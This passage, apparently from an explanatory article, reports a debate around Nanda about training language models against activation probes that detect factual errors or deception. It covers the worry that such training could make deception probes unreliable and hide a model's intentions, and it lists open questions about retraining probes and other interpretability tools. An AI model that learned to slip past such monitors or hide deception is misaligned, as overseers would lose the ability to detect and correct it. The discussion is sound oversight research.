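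Critics in the same discussion worry more about how companies would use the research than about the research itself. One argued that developers will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test whether a method hides problems. He also thought the engineering work would discourage companies from using activations in training unless the benefit was large, but another commenter estimated that the work would take a few days at most.

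The stakes are lower for a probe that detects factual errors than for one that detects deception. If training makes an error probe unreliable, developers can still detect the model's errors by comparing its answers with an answer key or checking them on the web, as Yeung and Ramaswamy did with their puzzles, but they have no answer key for a model's intentions. The two uses may not be fully separate, since a lie is also a false statement, and training against one kind of probe could affect the other. Nanda lists as open questions whether training against a fixed probe prevents researchers from training a new one afterwards, and whether it also disables other interpretability tools.
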